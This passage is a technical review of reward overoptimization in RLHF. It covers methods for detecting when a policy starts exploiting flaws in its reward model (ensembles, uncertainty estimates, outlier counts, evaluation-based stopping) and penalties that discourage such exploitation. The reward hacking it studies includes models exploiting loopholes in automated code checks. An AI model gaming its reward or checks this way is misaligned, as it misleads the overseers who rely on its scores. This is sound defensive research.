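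They also tried to use the mathematics data to derive a guaranteed upper limit on how much the selected answer could be overrated. With 80 pairs of answers for estimating the variance, the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61, while the variance was about 0.017. The resulting limit was no tighter than the one already implied by the range of the scores. A useful limit would have required roughly 100,000 pairs of answers with outside measures of their quality.

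## Has any signal warned of overoptimization during training?

Reward models' scores can't reveal an error that all the models share, so no warning computed from those scores is guaranteed to work. A signal could still work in practice if policies usually start writing unfamiliar text, or text on which reward models disagree, before their answers get worse. Testing this requires training runs in which someone also measured the quality of the answers.

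### What an early warning has to do

A useful warning appears before the gold reward starts to fall and does not appear in runs where quality keeps improving. It also predicts overoptimization better than measurements the developer already has, such as KL divergence or average response length.

The more often a developer checks a signal during training, the more likely a false alarm becomes. If a developer checks it at 50 checkpoints, and each check has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 39% of healthy runs will trigger at least one false alarm.

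Many studies report something weaker, which is that a signal rises along with the gap between the proxy and gold rewards. Almost anything that grows steadily during training will do that, including the step count. The gap also has no landmark at the peak. Take Gao and colleagues' curve for best-of-n, where the gold reward is d(α − βd), and suppose that the proxy reward is αd. The gap is then

αd − d(α − βd) = βd²

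The gap between proxy and gold reward grows from the start and continues to grow smoothly through the gold reward's peak at d = α/(2β), where the gap and the gold reward both equal α²/(4β). A signal that tracks the gap in its own arbitrary units would therefore need a threshold. The right threshold depends on α and β, which a developer can't estimate without gold scores.

According to *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), many developers run a separate quality evaluation only on the final checkpoint, or not at all. Among the numbers they already have during training, KL divergence is the strongest baseline for a warning signal. In the gold-model experiment, policies of two sizes peaked at almost the same KL divergence, so a developer who has found the peak once can reuse that value in a similar run.

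### A second reward model as a check

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) examined both calibration and training in one of the first large RLHF studies, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They compared reward margins on held-out pairs with how often people had preferred the higher-scoring response. A reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons was very well calibrated, while one trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness was slightly underconfident. The researchers took these results as a reason to trust the score as a reward, but only for prompts and responses like those in the training data.

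"Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" (Bai et al., 2022) split its human preference comparisons into two halves and trained a reward model on each. It then optimized a policy against the first model and used the second only to score the policy's responses. The two models gave similar scores early in training, but later the first gave higher scores than the second. This happened sooner with small reward models than with large ones. Good calibration on held-out pairs did not indicate when the scores would separate.

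This check requires only one extra reward model and half of the training data. A gap between the two scores shows that the policy is exploiting something peculiar to one of the models, but its answers may still be improving. Eisenstein and colleagues found such a gap when they picked the best of only four summaries, which is very mild optimization. A developer could instead stop training when the second model's score falls, much as developers stop ordinary training when the validation loss rises. But as Bai and colleagues pointed out, both models may reward the same flaw, in which case the second score keeps rising too.

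### Uncertainty from the last layer

A direct test against a gold reward came two years later. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, introduced AdvPO, which estimates uncertainty from the embedding e that the reward model's last layer turns into a score:

U = b · √(e′ M⁻¹ e), where M = λI + Σ eᵢeᵢ′

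The sum includes every response in the preference data, both chosen and rejected. The constant b sets the scale, and λ keeps the matrix invertible. For an infinitely wide network, the researchers derive that, with high probability, the score's error is at most U plus a constant.

AdvPO's formula resembles the one for the Bayesian linear head, but its M adds up the responses themselves instead of the differences within each pair. Suppose both responses in each of 100 training pairs have a politeness of 1. The comparisons then contain no information about what politeness is worth, and the Bayesian head gives a response with politeness 1 an uncertainty of 1 (if its constant c is 1). AdvPO's formula, with b and λ also set to 1, gives √(1/201), about 0.07, because the data include 200 polite responses. The formula measures how unfamiliar a response is, which can differ from how much the comparisons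 reveal about its score.

For the test, a gold model with 13 billion parameters labelled the comparisons, and the researchers flipped 30% of the labels at random. They trained 7-billion-parameter proxy reward models for two tasks, assistant dialogue and Reddit summaries, then ran PPO for 1,500 steps with no KL penalty to provoke severe overoptimization. They recorded the proxy reward, the gold reward and the uncertainty every 10 steps.

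On both tasks, the gold reward began to fall while the proxy reward kept rising, and the uncertainty generally rose as the gap between them widened. Disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter reward models tracked the gap less closely. On summaries, it didn't rise steadily as the gap widened, and neither did disagreement among five models.

The best evidence on timing comes from comparing AdvPO's uncertainty with that of a Gaussian process, another Bayesian method, which the researchers applied to the same embeddings. On the summarization task, the Gaussian process's uncertainty rose sharply between steps 100 and 500, when the proxy and gold rewards still agreed, so this reasonable-looking signal would have warned of overoptimization far too soon. AdvPO's uncertainty correctly showed no such rise. The comparison covers only one task, and the researchers gave it as their main reason for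 preferring AdvPO to the Gaussian process, so it isn't an independent test.

Zhang and colleagues set no alarm threshold, so there is no lead time or false-alarm rate to judge. Both ordinary PPO runs overoptimized, by design, so the experiment can't show how the signal behaves when PPO doesn't overoptimize. They also didn't compare the signal with KL divergence, which would be expected to rise without a penalty on it. In later experiments with human preferences, they picked AdvPO checkpoints with a high validation reward and no continuous rise in uncertainty, but they didn't test how much that rule helped.

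### Outliers in a compressed representation

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, took a different approach and changed the reward model itself. Their model, InfoRM, compresses each prompt and response into 128 or 256 numbers before computing the score. The compressed version of a response is a normal distribution, with a mean and a variance for each number, and training minimizes

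−log σ(reward margin) + β · (KL divergence of both representations from a standard normal distribution)

Keeping any information about a response raises the second term. Features that don't help predict preferences raise it without lowering the first, so the model tends to discard them. This idea is called the information bottleneck.

The warning signal compares the policy's current responses with those of the starting policy. In InfoRM's compressed space, the starting policy's responses form a cloud with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. The Mahalanobis distance of a new response s from the cloud is

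D = √((s − μ)′ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ))

This measures distance in standard deviations, so the same shift is a larger distance in a direction where the original responses varied less. If two independent variables have standard deviations of 2 and 0.2, a shift of 1 gives a distance of 0.5 in the first and 5 in the second.

If the cloud follows a normal distribution in k dimensions, D² follows a chi-squared distribution with k degrees of freedom. That gives each response a p-value, the chance that a response from the starting policy would lie at least as far from the centre. Miao and colleagues flag responses with a p-value below 0.01. The share of flagged responses is the Mahalanobis outlier probability (MOP). In 128 dimensions, a typical response lies about 11.3 from the centre, and responses beyond about 13.0 are flagged.

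An unchanged policy should have an outlier share of about 1%, which gives the signal a baseline that ensemble disagreement lacks. The real figure may be higher because the researchers remove extreme responses from the cloud to make it look more normal, which also narrows it.

They ran PPO with four language models: Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. GPT-4 judged which responses were reward hacking, meaning that they exploited flaws in the reward model. Across all four language models and prompts from 15 datasets, the hacked responses lay much farther from the cloud than the policy's other responses. The researchers also tracked the outlier share during training, for every language model on three of the datasets and for Llama2-7B on all 15. With an ordinary reward model, the share stayed low at first and then rose sharply. In the later stages of the same runs, GPT-4's preference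 for the policy over the starting policy weakened markedly.

Unlike the AdvPO test, this one included healthier runs. When InfoRM supplied the reward, the outlier share stayed low and the win rate held up much better. The researchers also varied β, the strength of the compression. The outlier share rose sharply late in training when β was below 0.1 but not when it was 0.1 or higher, and 0.1 also gave the best win rate. The outlier share therefore matched GPT-4's judgments about which settings were safe.

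There is less evidence on timing. According to the paper, MOP rises sharply when outliers appear, but this is true by definition because MOP is a count of outliers. To serve as an early warning, MOP would have to rise before the win rate falls. The researchers plot the two as separate curves and don't report how many steps separate the rise from the fall.

The researchers also used MOP to decide when to stop training, which is the nearest thing to a practical trial. With Llama2-7B and an ordinary reward model, this produced a much better policy than training to the end, on both AlpacaFarm (a set of general instructions) and Anthropic's helpfulness prompts. It also beat training with a KL penalty. The result appears as a chart, and the description doesn't give the outlier share that triggered the stop. The researchers didn't try stopping at a fixed KL divergence, response length or step. If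 a run gets worse towards the end, almost any earlier stopping point will improve it, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from MOP's timing.

The study also relies on GPT-4 for every measure of quality. GPT-4 judged the win rates and identified hacked responses using a prompt that listed three faults: severe repetition, excessive caution and straying from the question. It isn't surprising that responses with such conspicuous faults look unlike the starting policy's. A fluent, confident answer containing an invented fact has none of these faults, and it is unknown whether it would be an outlier. Developers would find this kind of exploit the hardest to spot by reading samples.

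The method depends on InfoRM's compression, because outliers in an ordinary reward model's internal space were scattered and didn't reliably match the hacked responses. A developer can train the policy against an ordinary reward model and use InfoRM only to monitor it, as the researchers did, but must then train a second reward model.

The policy's internal states may contain similar information. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a case in which a reward model had learned to favour apologies. The policy's internal states differed clearly between eight overoptimized responses and eight normal ones. Sixteen responses are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate. The internal states for the same response also changed as the policy trained, so a detector fitted at one checkpoint may not work at the next.

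### Disagreement on a task with checkable answers

A program can check answers to school mathematics problems, so experiments that use them don't need a gold model or a GPT-4 judge. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) used such problems to track ensemble disagreement during training. They first trained three versions of Qwen3-14B with DPO, using settings meant to hold one loosely, one moderately and one tightly to the original model. They then trained each version on mathematics problems to raise its average score from three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models, and tracked the share of correct answers.

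| Version | Reported hacking damage | Average disagreement | Onset of hacking | Correlation between disagreement and gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loosely held | 31.1 | 1.80 | "latest" | "moderate" |
| Moderately held | 43.0 | 2.03 | "middle" | "higher" |
| Tightly held | 145.8 | 2.09 | "earliest" | "highest" |

At face value, the run with the most hacking also had the most disagreement, as hoped. The paper describes the onset and the correlation in words but gives no numbers for either, though these two figures matter most for a warning.

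The measure of damage has a serious problem. It is calculated from the gap between the proxy reward and true accuracy, each divided by its starting value. For the loosely held version, this gap reached about −3 million. This could happen if the first batch contained no correct answers. The formula would then divide by a tiny constant of about 0.00000012, which would turn a later accuracy of 36% into 3 million.

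The gap was also negative for most of training, meaning that accuracy had grown more, relative to its starting value, than the proxy reward had. This is the opposite of overoptimization. The damage figures count only the periods when the gap was positive, so they leave out most of training.

The researchers report that the perfect match between tightness and damage is statistically significant, but three runs have six possible orders, so the predicted order would come up by chance one time in six. Their explanation, that tighter training makes the policy's output less varied, is also doubtful. The measured variety was almost identical in the three versions, and the proof in the appendix contradicts the proposition it is supposed to support.

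The tightly constrained version's responses were slightly closer to the reward models' training data than the loosely constrained version's, but the reward models disagreed about them more. A developer tracking distance from the training data would therefore have picked the loosely constrained run as the riskier one, while a developer tracking disagreement would have picked the other. The comparison would be worth repeating with more runs.

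### Signals from outside the reward model

A developer can also watch how the policy behaves. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a search agent, which looks things up over several turns, showed a spike in turns per task about 15 training steps before its reward fell. The paper suggests an alarm at roughly 1.5 times the normal number of turns. In overoptimization, however, the reward keeps rising while quality falls, and nobody has shown that the number of turns would change before that hidden decline.

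Another option is to run a separate benchmark during training and stop when the results get worse. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for companies that run many customers' training jobs on shared machines. The system stops a job after its evaluation score falls twice in a row and keeps the best checkpoint. The paper compares this with stopping when the training loss levels off, and with stopping every RLHF job 65% of the way through.

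| Stopping rule | Alarms that were right | Hacking runs caught | Healthy jobs stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two falls in evaluation score | 98.3% | 99.3% | 1.5% |
| Training loss levels off | 57.0% | 38.3% | 24.7% |
| Every RLHF job at 65% | 57.1% | 100% | 64.5% |

The researchers got these figures by simulating every job with formulas, and didn't train any models. In 60% of the RLHF jobs, the evaluation score rises to a peak between 55% and 75% of the way through and then declines. In the others it keeps rising, apart from some noise. A rule that looks for declines will naturally do well on curves built this way.

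The simulation's design also made the loss rule fail, because the simulated loss follows the same kind of curve in hacking and healthy runs. The rule's alarms were right 57.0% of the time, no better than stopping every RLHF job.

Even within the simulation, the 1.5% false-alarm rate makes EvalStop look slightly too good. A rule that stops every RLHF job would have a false-alarm rate of 100% if all the healthy jobs were RLHF jobs, but the table gives 64.5%. The healthy group apparently includes other kinds of fine-tuning, which that rule never stops. If EvalStop never stops them either, its false-alarm rate on healthy RLHF jobs is 1.5/64.5, or about 2.3%.

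The rule also performed worse when evaluations were noisier. When the noise in each score had a standard deviation of 0.05, 91.3% of alarms were right and the rule stopped 7.2% of healthy jobs. At 0.12, it caught only 69.6% of the hacking runs and stopped 14.0% of healthy jobs. The researchers say the main missing step is a test on records of real training runs.

EvalStop can't give an early warning either, because it waits for quality to fall twice. With an evaluation after every 15% of the run, the second fall comes more than 15% of the run after the peak. This delay wastes computing time, but the developer still has the best checkpoint. More frequent evaluations reduce the waste. The rule saved 24% of the planned computing time with an evaluation every 5% of the run, 10% with one every 15%, and less than 1% with one every 30%. A late alarm does limited harm if the developer saves checkpoints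 and can tell afterwards which was the best.

### Forecasts made before training

The earliest possible warning comes before training starts. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained Qwen3 models on programming problems whose automatic checks had loopholes. They defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the model's attempts exploited a loophole. Across 325 runs, the onset varied a good deal, even between runs with identical settings. Models that exploited loopholes more often at the start didn't always reach the onset sooner.

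For each programming problem, the simulator tracks the probabilities that an attempt is correct, that it exploits a loophole, and that it does neither. It does not use the model's weights. At every simulated step, it draws some attempts at random and updates the probabilities, using rules fitted to a few real runs. An attempt at one problem can change the probabilities for others.

Chance matters a lot in such a process. If 1% of attempts at a problem exploit the loophole, a batch of 16 attempts has a 15% chance of containing at least one exploit for training to reinforce, and a batch of 64 has a 47% chance. This may be why larger batches led to earlier hacking in the experiments.

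Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to 10 runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, then used it to forecast when hacking would begin in eight new training set-ups for a model with 4 billion. Its error for the median onset was 11.3%, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual onsets was 0.85. Running each set-up five times and using the results to predict five further runs was less accurate, with an error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67. Onset varies a lot between runs, so five runs are a small sample. The researchers also used the forecasts to choose the order of the training problems, and the model then trained for 96.6% longer before hacking took over.

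This works because the researchers had a detector for the exploits. A developer with such a detector could simply count exploits during training. With a learned reward model, nobody knows beforehand which flaw the policy will find, so developers can't count exploits or fit the simulator to them. The variation between identical runs is still relevant to RLHF, because if onset varies as much there, a stopping point tuned on one run may be wrong for the next.

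### What fresh labels would cost

The most dependable check is to have people label some of the current policy's responses. These labels could show, for example, whether a reward model that picked the preferred response in 72% of pairs before training now does so in only 66%. Machine translation of the responses caused roughly that drop in LeVine and colleagues' experiment. The reward model's own confidence can't replace the labels, because it stayed high under mild changes to the text while accuracy fell.

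Let p₀ be the original accuracy and p₁ the lower one. For a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 90% chance of detecting the drop, the number of labelled pairs is

n = ((1.645 · √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 1.282 · √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁))²

With 72% and 66%, the top of the fraction is 0.739 + 0.607 = 1.346. Dividing by 0.06 and squaring gives about 500 pairs. This assumes that the developer already knows the original accuracy precisely. The cost rises quickly under less convenient conditions:

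| What the developer wants to detect | Labelled pairs needed |
|---|---|
| A drop from 72% to 66%, original accuracy known | about 500 |
| The same drop, original accuracy also estimated from a sample | about 1,000 in each of two samples |
| A drop from 72% to 69%, original accuracy known | about 2,000 |
| A drop from 72% to 66%, with 20 checks and a 5% chance of any false alarm in the whole run | about 970 per check |

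Monitoring a healthy run with twenty checks of 500 pairs each would take 10,000 labels and still carry a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Reducing that chance to 5% would take over 19,000 labels.

Accuracy can also fall without a drop in quality. As training makes a policy's responses more alike, pairs of them become harder to tell apart, so accuracy can fall even if the reward model is no worse than before. People can measure quality directly by comparing the current checkpoint's responses with those from an earlier checkpoint, but the gold reward hardly changes near its peak, so the two sets will be almost equally good there. If people prefer the newer responses 47% of the time instead of 50%, detecting the difference takes about 2,400 comparisons.

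A signal that is easy to compute could reduce the number of labels needed, even if it isn't reliable enough to justify stopping a run. If a developer used the outlier share or the last-layer uncertainty to pick three of 20 checkpoints and checked each with 500 labeled pairs, they would need 1,500 labels instead of 10,000. A false alarm would then waste 500 labels rather than end a healthy run. A missed alarm would do as much harm as before, and none of the tests on real training runs measured how often their signals miss overoptimization.

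## What happens when the uncertainty estimate becomes a penalty?

An alarm doesn't change what the policy is trained to do, so someone has to notice it and stop the run. A developer can instead subtract the uncertainty from the reward, so that the policy gains less from responses the reward model can't judge. A review of the statistics of RLHF, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), gives the general form as

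r(x, y) − w · u(x, y)

where u is the uncertainty estimate and the weight w sets how cautious the policy should be. Researchers call this approach pessimism. It needs no alarm threshold, and it lets the policy keep improving wherever the reward model has enough data.

### Three rules for an ensemble

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste et al., 2023) compares three ways of combining an ensemble's scores into one reward. The mean rule takes the average score. Worst-case optimization takes the lowest score. Uncertainty-weighted optimization takes the average minus w times the variance of the scores. The table applies these rules to two invented responses, with w = 0.5.

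| Response | Scores | Mean | Worst case | Uncertainty-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 2.4, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.6 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| Unusual | 1, 3, 3, 3, 5 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.2 |

The mean rule favours the unusual response, while the other two rules favour the familiar one.

The researchers repeated the 2022 gold-model experiment with openly available models. A 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences provided the gold reward. The proxies had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters, and the policy had 1.4 billion. Each ensemble had five members, trained on the same comparisons but with different random seeds. In one condition, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels, because human annotators typically agree only 60–75% of the time.

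The best-of-n experiments used up to 12,500 samples, or about 8.4 nats of KL divergence. With the 44-million-parameter proxies, ensembles achieved a final gold reward about 30% higher than the average single reward model with clean labels, and about 75% higher with noisy ones. The gold reward never fell under the worst-case or uncertainty-weighted rule, but it did fall under the mean rule when the labels were noisy.

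With PPO and no KL penalty, the two pessimistic rules reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it and barely reduced gold reward. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which considerably limited how much the policy improved.

The researchers also measured how often each final policy's response had a higher gold score than that of a policy optimized against a single reward model. These are the results with noisy labels:

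| Method and proxy size | Mean rule | Uncertainty-weighted rule |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n, 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Best-of-n, 44 million | 57.8% | 58.2% |
| Best-of-n, 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% |
| PPO, 7 million | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| PPO, 1.3 billion | 56.2% | 63.1% |

In best-of-n, most of the benefit came from averaging, and the penalty added little. In PPO, the penalty added 7 to 8 points, which makes sense if reinforcement learning is better than best-of-n at finding responses that only one ensemble member overrates.

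Validation loss did not predict which single reward models would fail. In one set of five, the model with the highest loss was not overoptimized, while others with lower losses were.

Later results with larger models are less favourable to pessimism. Miao and colleagues compared policies trained with their InfoRM reward model against policies trained with each ensemble rule. On helpfulness prompts with Mistral-7B, the mean rule did better against InfoRM than the worst-case rule did. InfoRM's policy won 40% of comparisons against the mean rule and 56% against the worst-case rule. With Llama2-7B, the worst-case rule did better, as InfoRM's policy won 49% against the mean rule and 44% against the worst-case rule. In Afrin and Shihab's best-of-32 test, neither pessimistic rule clearly beat the plain average.

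### One formula for all three rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the three rules from a single formula. They treat the reward for a response as a probability distribution p instead of a number. They then imagine an opponent who replaces p with another distribution Q to make the reward look as low as possible, but who pays a price for moving away from p. The effective reward is the lowest value the opponent can reach for

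average of r under Q + β · KL(Q ‖ p)

Here β is the KL coefficient from policy training, written as λ in earlier sections. The opponent's best choice shifts probability towards low rewards:

Q(r) = p(r) · e^(−r/β) / C, where C is the average of e^(−r/β) under p

Since log(Q/p) = −r/β − log C, the price β · KL(Q ‖ p) equals −(average of r under Q) − β log C. Adding this to the average of r under Q cancels the average and leaves

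effective reward = −β log C

If p is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then C = e^(−μ/β + σ²/(2β²)), and the effective reward is exactly

μ − σ²/(2β)

This is uncertainty-weighted optimization with w = 1/(2β). When β is very large, the penalty on changes prevents the opponent from making any, and the effective reward is the mean. As β approaches zero, the penalty on changes disappears, and the effective reward of an ensemble approaches its lowest score.

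An ensemble of five gives five scores, not a normal distribution, and the difference matters when β is small. For the unusual response with scores of 1, 3, 3, 3 and 5, the two versions of the formula give:

| β | Exact formula, −β log C | Normal formula, μ − σ²/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.92 | 2.92 |
| 2 | 2.61 | 2.60 |
| 0.5 | 1.78 | 1.40 |
| 0.2 | 1.32 | −1.00 |

At β = 0.2, the normal formula gives −1, although no ensemble member scored the response below 1. Hahami and colleagues point out that this is too pessimistic but still recommend the normal formula as the default for small ensembles, because a few scores aren't enough to estimate the finer shape of the distribution.

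The derivation doesn't determine how large the uncertainty penalty should be. The penalty on the opponent and the KL penalty on the policy have different purposes, but the researchers set them equal for simplicity. With a KL coefficient of 0.01, their default weight would be 1/0.02 = 50, whereas Coste and colleagues used weights of 0.1 and 0.5. The paper is purely theoretical, so it doesn't show whether the default works.

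Probability theory doesn't require pessimism either. The same paper shows that a standard Bayesian treatment, which averages over the possible rewards, gives μ + σ²/(2β), so uncertainty raises the effective reward. The uncertainty term is subtracted when the aim is to protect against the worst case.

A third option is to have the policy produce a variety of responses, each of which is best under a different plausible reward function. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this on mathematics problems with an ensemble of noisy judges and found it more robust than pessimistic ensembles.

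### Why the scale of the uncertainty matters

Suppose an unusual response has a mean score of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, and β is 0.2. Its effective reward is 3 − 1/0.4 = 0.5. If the reward model instead estimates the standard deviation as 0.5, the estimated variance is a quarter of the true value, and the effective reward is 3 − 0.25/0.4 = 2.375.

That error can reverse the policy's preference. A familiar response with a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1 has an effective reward of 1.475. If the familiar and unusual responses start out equally likely and their standard deviations are correct, the ideal policy makes the familiar response about 130 times as likely as the unusual one. If both standard deviations are half what they should be, the policy instead makes the unusual response about 80 times as likely.

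The same mistake wouldn't affect an alarm whose threshold is set at the 99th percentile of the starting policy's uncertainties. Halving every uncertainty also halves the threshold, so the alarm flags the same responses. An alarm therefore mainly needs a sensible threshold and higher uncertainty for riskier responses. A penalty also needs the uncertainty to be on the right scale relative to the reward.

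Tuning w can correct a constant error in scale. If every standard deviation is half what it should be, multiplying w by four restores the right penalty. But choosing w well requires an outside measure of quality, and no single weight can correct the penalty if the reward model underestimates uncertainty more for unusual responses than for familiar ones.

Small ensembles also make the penalty noisy. According to Hahami and colleagues, the typical error in a variance estimated from five members is √(2/4), or 71%, for normally distributed scores. In the example, an error of that size would put the effective reward anywhere from about −1.3 to 2.3. Reducing the error to 10% would take about 200 members.

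Other sources of uncertainty also have problems of scale. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes one option, which is to prompt a language model for a range of possible rewards, from a to b, and use (b − a)²/12 as the variance. If the ranges were half as wide as they should be, the penalty would be a quarter of its correct size. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) computes each response's uncertainty relative to the reward distributions of recent responses in the same training run. This reference point moves as the policy changes, so the same value may mean something different late in training.

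A low ECE on preference pairs doesn't show that the scale is right, because ECE measures the predicted probabilities and not the spread around each score. A badly calibrated prediction can still make a useful reward. Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, attached three scoring heads to one shared network and used the lowest of their scores. They describe this minimum as "technically miscalibrated", since its confident predictions were right more often than their probabilities implied. Policies trained on it still reached about the same gold reward as those trained on three full reward models.

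### Pessimism inside the reward model

A developer can also train the reward model itself to be pessimistic. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, start from an ordinary reward model and fine-tune it to minimize

(average score of best-of-n winners − average score of reference responses) + c · Bradley-Terry loss

At each step, PET samples responses and picks the ones the current reward model scores highest. It then lowers their scores relative to those of responses from a reference policy. The second term counteracts this, so a response keeps its high score only if lowering it would make the reward model fit the human comparisons worse.

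The PET experiments used Reddit summaries and models with 1 billion parameters. A larger language model compared the policies' summaries with ones written by people.

| Reward model used in PPO | Win rate with KL penalty | KL divergence | Win rate without KL penalty | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 9.2 | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 11.6 | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without a KL penalty, quality collapsed with the ordinary reward model but not with the pessimistic one. But the best pessimistic result was hardly better than the best ordinary one, so on this task PET mostly replaced the KL penalty. On a second task, continuing film reviews with a positive tone, PET reached a true reward of 98.3, compared with 91.8 for ordinary PPO with a KL penalty.

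These results also show that pessimism can make an alarm based on KL divergence unreliable. A threshold based on the ordinary reward model would have raised a false alarm long before the pessimistic run reached 114. PET also produces no separate uncertainty estimate that a developer could monitor. Its theoretical guarantee covers only policies whose responses are well represented in the preference data, and assumes the network can express the true reward.

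### Asking a stronger judge

A penalty on uncertainty lowers the score of every uncertain response, including the good ones. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that a cheap judge should instead request further guidance when its uncertainty is high, which requires well-calibrated uncertainty.

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) built a system of this kind in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*. Their 8-billion-parameter reward model reads two responses together, which avoids the arbitrary constant in ordinary scores. It predicts the margin between the responses and separately estimates epistemic uncertainty, which grows as a pair becomes less like the training data. If the uncertainty exceeds a threshold, the system sends the pair to DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model that reasons before giving a verdict. The researchers left out aleatoric uncertainty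 because a better judge can't settle a question on which people disagree.

They compared this with sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs. RM-Bench is a test in which judging by style often leads to the wrong answer.

| Share of pairs sent to the judge | RewardBench, most uncertain | RewardBench, random | RM-Bench, most uncertain | RM-Bench, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | 87.3% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
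| About a quarter | 90.6% | 88.2% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| Just over 40% | 91.6% | 89.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| All | 92.3% | 92.3% | 88.1% | 88.1% |

The uncertainty estimate clearly identified pairs where the judge's help was useful, but it missed many errors. On the hardest part of RM-Bench, accuracy was 65.3% when the system sent just over 40% of all pairs to the judge, compared with 78.9% when the judge decided every pair. The whole difference comes from pairs that the system didn't send to the judge because the reward model's uncertainty was below the threshold.

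The gains in policy training were smaller. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, the policy's win rate was 28.1% with the reward model alone. It rose to 29.8% when the system sent the most uncertain 18% of pairs to the judge, and to 28.5% when it sent a similar number at random. The 1.3-point difference between uncertainty-based and random selection may be partly chance.

The order of the uncertainty estimates matters more than their scale for routing, as it does for an alarm, because the developer can set the threshold to fit the budget. Unlike a penalty, routing also produces new verdicts on the current policy's responses.

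### Using one measure for both purposes

A penalty based on the uncertainty estimate trains the policy to keep that estimate low. The estimate may then stay low even if quality falls, which would make it unreliable as an alarm.

Suppose a policy can exploit an ensemble in two ways, neither of which improves the answer. Odd formatting raises the average score by 2, but the members disagree about it, with a standard deviation of 1. Padding raises the average score by 1.5, and the members nearly agree, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Under the mean rule, the policy gains more from the formatting, and an alarm set at 0.5 would go off. With the penalty and β = 0.2, the formatting is worth 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 and the padding is worth 1.5 − 0.025 = 1.475. The policy now learns to pad instead, and the alarm doesn't go off because the members share the same error.

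No published experiment seems to have tested this conflict directly. The closest evidence comes from Coste and colleagues, who tracked ensemble variance during PPO. With noisy labels, the variance grew about 2.5-fold under the mean rule but only about 20% under the uncertainty-weighted rule. They conclude that the penalty stopped the policy from exploiting individual reward models, and the higher gold reward supports this. But the uncertainty-weighted rule didn't fully prevent overoptimization when there was no KL penalty, so quality may have fallen while disagreement barely rose. They plot variance and gold reward separately and don't test variance as a warning of overoptimization.

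Miao and colleagues propose using one measure as both an alarm and a penalty. The alarm counts responses that lie unusually far from the starting policy's in InfoRM's compressed space, and the penalty subtracts a multiple of that distance from the reward. In tests with Llama2-7B, GPT-4 preferred the policy trained with this penalty to one trained with InfoRM alone in 39% of comparisons on harmlessness and preferred the other in 16%, with the rest tied. On helpfulness, the figures were 28% and 24%. The penalty therefore seems useful, but a low outlier count in a run that uses it would mainly show that the penalty had worked as designed, and would be weaker evidence of good answers than the same count in a run without it.

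A direct test would train policies with and without the penalty and measure the gold reward throughout. It would also record two uncertainty estimates in every run, the one used in the penalty and another that plays no part in training. If the conflict is real, the first estimate should miss more declines in gold reward in runs with the penalty than in runs without it, and the second should detect some of the declines that the first misses. In practice, a developer could monitor training with a second reward model, as Bai and colleagues did, preferably one with different pretraining. The two models may still share errors, so it would also help to send the stronger judge a random sample of the pairs on which the reward model is confident.
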